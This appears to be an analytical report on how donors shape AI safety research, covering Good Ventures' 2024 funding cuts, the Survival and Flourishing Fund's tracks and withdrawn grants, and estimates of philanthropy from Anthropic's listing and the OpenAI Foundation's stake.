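Whether research on AI's present harms seems neglected also depends on which donors one counts. Such research had its own backers, though they gave much less than Open Philanthropy. DAIR, for example, opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

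### Topics, people and silence

Money could narrow a field in three ways, and each would leave different traces.

A donor can choose topics, as Open Philanthropy did openly when it starred its favourite research areas in its 2025 technical call. A donor can also choose people, by funding some researchers and not others or by deciding who evaluates applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that two of the evaluators in its main track in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár sat on the fund's Fairness Track that year and would probably have disagreed with Soares about which risks deserve the most money.

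Grantees may also practise **self-censorship**, avoiding subjects or opinions that they think a donor will dislike. The donor may not have asked them to, and may not actually object. This kind of influence leaves the fewest traces, because the paper or blog post never appears.

### Good Ventures drops some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It said it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage properly with everything it funded. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

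Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas that had lost eligibility for funding. Readers of *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), a forum post by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, pieced one together in the comments. It included the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that his organisation had also lost its eligibility, although it works on AI safety.

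Moskovitz told critics in the same thread that each additional area used up energy, attention and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". He said digital minds research, for example, could lead the public to think AI safety was about machines waking up, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He thought the subject mattered morally and hoped another donor would take it on.

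He also said the public held him responsible for whatever his grantees did later. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. In 2019, Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin.

Habryka argued that this was more a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" than a shorter list of topics. Moskovitz partly agreed, writing that he had needed "broad strokes" because he couldn't know every grantee. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, even if funding it did more good than harm. He objected to its habit of judging someone's ideas on one subject separately from their other opinions, which he thought made room for people he loathed. By the donor's own account, Good Ventures was therefore choosing people as well as topics.

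The thread also contains rare evidence of people holding back. Habryka had the impression that Moskovitz's decisions had created a "chilling effect" among Open Philanthropy's own staff. Moskovitz accepted this, and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Habryka had just lost a funder and was giving an impression, not survey results, but a donor has little reason to concede such a point if he thinks it false. Still, dozens of people, including some grantees, were criticising the field's largest donor directly, so the effect was far from complete.

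It is unclear how much research was lost. Berger agreed that his staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of the grants they considered their best, but he did not agree that the change was necessarily "huge". Other donors covered some of the gap. Macroscopic's interests include AI welfare, and Longview has run a private fund for work on digital minds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed Habryka's organisation in 2025.

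Part of the policy lasted less than 16 months. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy said Good Ventures would again consider its recommendations on digital minds, as well as more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. In 2026 Moskovitz also agreed to give through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons.

Habryka's more lasting complaint was that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building ways for other donors to give, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A cause is in much less danger when one donor drops it if it can turn to others. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". According to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy had by then begun working with other funders at scale, as Good Ventures neared the spending level its founders wanted.

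### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's blocked grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to build disagreement into its grantmaking. In 2024 it created a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with evaluators who hold that value. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* explains that one political side or the other tends to champion such values, so a panel that needs agreement from both sides may neglect them.

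Separate tracks don't guarantee a balance between the values, because the funders' confidence in each evaluator determines how much money the evaluator directs. The table compares the 2026 plans with the recommendations as they stood in mid-October, using figures from SFF and Manifund.

| | Evaluators | Planned | Recommended | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main Track | 6 | $10–20 million | $13.5 million | 21% |
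| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $31.2 million | 49% |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $8.0 million | 13% |
| Average of all evaluators' views | none | not given | $10.4 million | 16% |

The Fairness Track received twice the maximum planned for it, and the Freedom Track received nearly eight times its planned maximum. The tracks may have added variety, but two donors still decided which set of values would guide about half of the funding.

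Some of the evaluators' choices never became grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the fund, can decline to arrange a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. Manifund reports that in September 2026 SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the year's process had caused confusion, delay and "backlash from some Evaluators".

Much of the confusion concerned the new advisory panel, the nine outside organisations that SFC had asked about disputed grants. Members gave a positive or negative opinion, or abstained, and SFC made the decision. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), early messages had wrongly told evaluators that the panel would vote and could veto grants. Ashkie took responsibility for the error.

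Four of the nine members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. SFC wanted members who knew the work, and it invited organisations it had already worked with or recommended for funding. But a member may be judging a rival for the same donors' money. SFC usually tells evaluators how many members were for and against a grant, but only its staff and the funders see who said what. Members can therefore speak freely, but an applicant cannot answer an objection or point out that it came from a competitor.

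One evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* about confusing new rules intended to stop "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. Another evaluator commented on the post that SFF had suggested he hold off writing about his main concern until it settled its policy in September. The funder was asking for silence, but only temporarily and from an evaluator rather than a grantee, and he felt free to mention the request in public.

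Manifund reports that SFF announced a recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it three days later over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF did not cite the quality of his research as a reason. He had received an earlier, faster grant.

A donor may refuse to fund someone whose conduct appals him, and few people would want to fund calls for violence. But "contrary to the values of SFF" is a vague standard, and other grantees now know that they can lose a grant over a public remark even after SFF has announced it. Cautious grantees may avoid saying things that SFF would not object to. SFC also expects to turn down more grants as too risky if AI causes more chaos. A published rule with examples would limit unnecessary caution among grantees.

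### Company and government money

Evidence about other kinds of research funding is much stronger, mainly because medical researchers have collected it for decades. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined many comparisons of drug and device studies. They found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27 percent more likely than others to report favourable results on whether the product worked. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

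The parallel with drug companies fits AI companies that test their own models better than it fits AI safety donors, who are not selling a product. Donors can still want a particular conclusion, and some of the largest have owned shares in Anthropic. But no one has compared the findings of donor-funded and other AI safety research in this way.

Companies can also block inconvenient research directly. Gebru left Google in 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf wrote an introduction to the journal issue that published both the Ahmed study and *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In it, they argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seems to limit what mainstream computer science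 can publish (reported in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). A researcher who wants to leave Google because of its restrictions may need a donor's funding to do so.

Government funding is not neutral either. After a change of president in 2025, the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation. Good Ventures' withdrawal a year earlier was gentler and affected far fewer people.

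The most useful study on this question is Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), which examined how American medical researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. It took a great deal of money to get scientists to change their research topics even slightly. If the same held in AI safety, calls for proposals would mostly attract people already working on similar topics. But AI safety is a young field, and many of its researchers lack the security of a university post, so funding may change what they work on more easily.

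### What would show an effect

To test whether a call for proposals changes what researchers study, one could compare the topics of applicants' and non-applicants' papers before and after the call. Suppose the eight topics that Open Philanthropy starred in 2025 rose from 20 to 30 percent of applicants' papers, and from 20 to 27 percent of non-applicants' papers. Only about 3 points of the applicants' 10-point rise would then look like an effect of the call. That estimate could be too high, because funders star topics that are about to become popular anyway, or too low, because people who don't apply still read the list.

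Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it would be more reliable. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. The fund would have had little influence on those teams' topics if most of them did the same research with other money, but a great deal if they went back to unrelated work. Researchers could also compare the number of papers and new entrants in digital minds research before, during and after Good Ventures paused its funding for the field.

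A survey could estimate how many researchers censor themselves without anyone having to admit it. Half of the respondents would get a list of four harmless statements, and the other half would get the same four plus "I have left criticism of a funder out of something I published". Everyone would report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averaged 1.6 and the second 1.9, that would mean about 30 percent have held back criticism. The estimate would be rough because the method needs hundreds of respondents and the field is small.

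Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for AI safety. The closest is a breakdown of one funder's grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that about 86 percent of SFF's $34.33 million went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. This shows what SFF funded that year, but not whether anyone changed subject to get the money.

To study this question further, researchers would need to see rejected proposals, which most funders keep private. They could start with Manifund, where unfunded proposals are public, and check what those applicants worked on next.

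## What will fortunes made in AI companies add?

Most of the donors who have shaped AI safety so far got rich from Facebook, Skype or cryptocurrency. The next large fortunes are in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their holders say they will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on good causes. Very little of this money has visibly reached AI safety organisations, and estimates of how much will follow differ enormously.

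### Who holds the shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that OpenAI began as, owns about 26 percent of the company. Because the shares already belong to a charity, no individual can change their mind about donating them. In late 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing AI's risks, but did not say how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

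Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that they are free to go back on this. Founders often hold on to shares to keep control of their company, but these founders should have less need to. A special share gives the seven 50.1 percent of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so they could presumably give away most of their other shares and stay in charge.

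Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, adding three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate and one for each share from staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. About half of the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion. If both figures are right, about $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the three-to-one match.

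In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fourth source, a Public Benefit Fund that will hold 5 percent of the company's shares. Anthropic will own the fund as a limited liability company, so the fund can pay groups of people directly as well as donate. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political giving. It has named AI's effect on workers as one focus, but has said little about safety research.

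### Ransohoff's estimate

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of this money before Anthropic announced its fund. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), she called her calculation "napkin math".

| Source | Calculation in May 2026 | Assets |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900 billion | about $90 billion |
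| Anthropic's employees, with matching | raised from an earlier estimate | about $60 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $370 billion** |

The earlier estimate put the employees' charitable accounts at $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that range to a $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, so $60 billion was a cautious estimate.

Ransohoff then assumed that these donors would want to spend 10 percent of the total each year, or $37 billion. She chose 10 percent because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent a year and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. For her upper figure, she doubled both companies' valuations and raised the rate to 15 percent. That gives $111 billion, which she rounded to $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so the new money would add 6 to 17 percent.

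She was estimating what donors would like to spend if they found good enough projects. She also warned that the companies could fail as FTX did, that their listings could be delayed, and that donors might spend more slowly.

### One company has listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026) and fell 13 percent on the second (Faisal, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, 2026), to about $84.50.

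*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the value of the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The pledge gains or loses about $7.5 billion with every $100 billion change in Anthropic's value. That value can change quickly. In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, and a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026).

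OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, days after Anthropic, according to *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (The Next Web, 2026). *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027. Until then, the Foundation's stake has no market price. It is worth about $222 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI given in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI is reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would raise the stake's value to $325 billion.

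With OpenAI valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at its offer price, Ransohoff's three sources are worth about $400 billion. That total has grown less than Anthropic's valuation, partly because Anthropic's founders own about 10 percent of the company, not the 13 percent she assumed. Anthropic's new fund adds $70 billion.

### A low case and a high case

In the low case below, both companies lose half their value, and founders and employees honor only half of their pledges. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund pay out 1 percent a year, and individuals pay out 5 percent a year of what they give. In the high case, both companies double in value, everyone honors their pledges, and all four sources pay out 15 percent a year. Figures are in billions of dollars.

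| | Value now | Low case, per year | High case, per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Foundation | 222 | 1.1 | 66.5 |
| Anthropic's founders | 112 | 1.4 | 33.6 |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | 66 | 0.8 | 19.7 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 0.4 | 21.1 |
| **Total** | **470** | **3.7** | **140.9** |

The high case is 38 times the low one. Most of the gap comes from payout rates, which make almost an eightfold difference, while share prices make a fourfold difference. Broken pledges matter little, because well over half of the money already belongs to the OpenAI Foundation or is due to go to Anthropic's fund.

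Critics of Ransohoff's estimate have focused on the payout rate. *What if the third wave is a puddle*, a post on an effective altruism forum, cites Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, who argues that the very rich have given about 1.2 percent a year. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the rate at 1 to 1.5 percent, but thinks Ransohoff's estimate could also be far too low.

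The critics' 1.2 percent is a share of a rich person's total wealth, while Ransohoff's 10 percent is a share of money already set aside for charity. The founders' whole stake is worth about $140 billion, so they would give $1.7 billion a year if they behaved like other very rich people, and $11.2 billion at Ransohoff's rate. The critics' rate is a reasonable warning about the founders, but it is of little use for predicting what the OpenAI Foundation will give, because the foundation can't spend its shares on personal purchases.

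The Foundation's own plans are a better guide to its payout. It aims to commit at least $1 billion over a year, less than half a percent of its stake. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth*, an essay that doubts many of the pledges, assumes that the Foundation must pay out 5 percent a year because it is a private foundation. That would be about $11 billion. If the rule does apply, the Foundation will soon have to spend much faster.

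### What they have paid so far

The OpenAI Foundation's first grants went mostly to community groups. It gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025 and later added $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* described more than $130 million of AI resilience grants in June, but by 1 November there was still no public list of recipients, according to Manifund. By late September the Foundation had approved over $750 million of grants across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Its $1 billion goal counts approved grants, so it could meet the goal while grantees are still waiting for much of the money.

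Safety researchers can't apply to the OpenAI Foundation. Its *Committing to communities* (2026) describes a $50 million open call, but that was for community nonprofits and closed in July. The Foundation's AI resilience programme has only three publicly named staff, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. It was recruiting a programme officer for AI model safety in the autumn, so more grants in that area seem likely.

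Anthropic's employees may have given more than the Foundation has. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists a $2 billion expense to match shares that staff donated in August. Anthropic settled the expense in October with about 28 million shares. Staff gave about $0.7 billion if every donor had the three-to-one match, or $2 billion if every donor had the one-to-one match, so the total with matching is between $2.7 billion and $4 billion.

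The prospectus contradicts Faisal's claim that none of the money has been given yet. But if staff put their August gifts in donor-advised funds, the money may not have funded any research so far.

### How much might go to AI safety?

None of these donors has promised AI safety a fixed share. The $130 million for AI resilience is about 13 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion goal, but the programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Only the part the foundation calls AI model safety, which includes independent testing, new industry standards and basic research, clearly counts as AI safety work.

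Anthropic's employees will probably give a larger share. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism. The movement's other priorities include global health and the welfare of farmed and wild animals. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expects some of the money to go to causes that most philanthropists overlook.

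AI safety would receive about $185 million a year in the low case, if it gets 5 percent of the money, and about $28 billion a year in the high case, if it gets 20 percent. Manifund expects the field's main funders to give $1.85 billion in 2026, so the low case would add a tenth of that amount and the high case 15 times that amount. A middle case assumes today's valuations, all pledges kept, a 3 percent payout and a tenth of the money for safety. It would provide $1.4 billion a year, increasing the field's funding by three-quarters, but this is only about a twentieth of the high case.

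### Why the money may be slow

Most of Anthropic's shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, or until as late as May 2027. The founders may have to wait a year. Employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, but Pollard reports that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The OpenAI Foundation has no public market for its shares.

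Donor-advised funds could add years to the wait before charities receive this money. Allardice and Goldberg note that Fidelity Charitable, which sponsors such funds, took in nearly $16 billion in 2024, more than any other American charity. An early Anthropic employee might put $1 million of shares in one of these accounts, where a match adds $3 million. If she pays out a quarter of the balance each year, charities will have $2.3 million after three years, ignoring any change in the shares' value. If she pays out 5 percent a year, they will have about $570,000.

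The listing removes one tax reason for using these accounts, since donors can generally deduct the full value of freely traded shares given to a private foundation. But few employees will want the trouble of running a foundation, so most will probably still prefer an account.

People also disagree about whether there is enough to fund. Ransohoff thinks American charities could absorb another $50 billion a year, but doubts that there are $50 billion worth of projects these donors would find compelling. Spending that much would take 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* answers that the money won't be hard to spend, because American giving grew by $30 billion last year. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the US already has 1.8 million nonprofits, and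 objects to technology donors who want to rebuild the sector in their own image.

The critics have a good case on poverty or housing, where experienced charities could use more money now, but a weaker one on AI safety, because very few of those 1.8 million nonprofits can study how a model deceives its overseers. If each person costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the $1.4 billion in the middle case would pay for about 4,700 people, and the $28 billion in the high case for more than 90,000. Some of the money could go to computing power, but somebody still has to design the experiments, and the field is already short of people who can judge which ones to fund.

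### Longview, Coefficient and the new donors

Longview Philanthropy's advice would suit an engineer who has $5 million in a donor-advised fund, plans to give at least $1 million a year and has no time to study grantees. She would still make the final decision on each grant. Someone giving over $100,000 can instead contribute to one of Longview's private funds and let Longview's staff choose the grants.

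Longview directed over $75 million across all its causes in 2025 and expects a "substantially bigger" figure for 2026. It lists 37 staff, ten of them in its AI programme. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. That experience should help new donors avoid obvious mistakes. But if most new donors hire the same few advisers, the field will gain money but few independent opinions.

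Coefficient Giving is expanding its advice to rich donors. In October it put Joe Huston in charge of that work, and it is looking for people who give more than $250,000 a year. Through Project Tailwind, it is also trying to start organisations that could use the new money. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. But Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much would come, because each donor will decide individually.

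Some grantees are already growing in anticipation of donations from these fortunes. BlueDot Impact went from six staff to 20 in six months and plans to have around 50 within a year. Astralis aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027, but it will have to raise the money elsewhere because it refuses donations from AI companies' employees.

Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) predicts that AI money will change less than people think, and recalls similar excitement over the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations. For a safety organisation, expanding too early could be worse than expanding too late. A team that hires 30 people in expectation of gifts in 2027 may have to dismiss them if Anthropic's shares fall before the lock-up ends.

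### Should safety research depend on AI companies' success?

People who work at Anthropic and OpenAI understand the technology, and many of them worry about it. It also seems fair that fortunes made by creating a risk should help pay to reduce it. If safety groups refuse the money, they are unlikely to find another source of that size, and the donors may spend the money on something else. Once an employee has given her shares to a charity, she can't get them back, even if she dislikes what its researchers find.

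Berger argues that philanthropy can pay for checks on AI before governments are ready to regulate, and says of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Gifts from thousands of employees are also harder for a company to control than a research budget. Anthropic, for example, can choose what its own safety team works on, but not what a nonprofit supported by a former engineer works on.

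The main objection is that the amount of money rises and falls with the companies' share prices. At the offer price, the founders' pledge, the employees' gifts and the Public Benefit Fund are together worth about $248 billion. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's shares would cut that by about $25 billion, more than 13 times what the field's main funders expect to give in 2026. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or who argues for slowing AI down, could therefore reduce her own field's funding. That could affect what she chooses to study even if nobody threatens her.

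A major AI accident could send AI shares down just when governments and the public most want independent research, and the money to pay for it would shrink within days. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund independent testing, but damaging results for OpenAI's models would reduce the value of the foundation's main asset, its stake in OpenAI.

The objection matters less for training courses and research on how to align AI systems. They can probably take this money without losing much credibility, especially if donors pay several years of general support in advance. Testers who publish judgements on particular companies would risk more of their credibility, and METR already turns down gifts from those companies' staff. New donors could still help testers indirectly by taking over some of the research grants that Coefficient now pays for. Coefficient could then spend more of Moskovitz's Facebook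 money on testing, though his early investment in Anthropic means that even this money is not entirely neutral.

Donors can also weaken the link by selling their shares as soon as the rules allow and moving the proceeds into assets unrelated to AI. An employee with a donor-advised fund could do so in 2027, and would then no longer have to worry that a critical report might shrink her next grant. This would be much harder for the OpenAI Foundation, because its stake is so large that selling it quickly would push down the share price.
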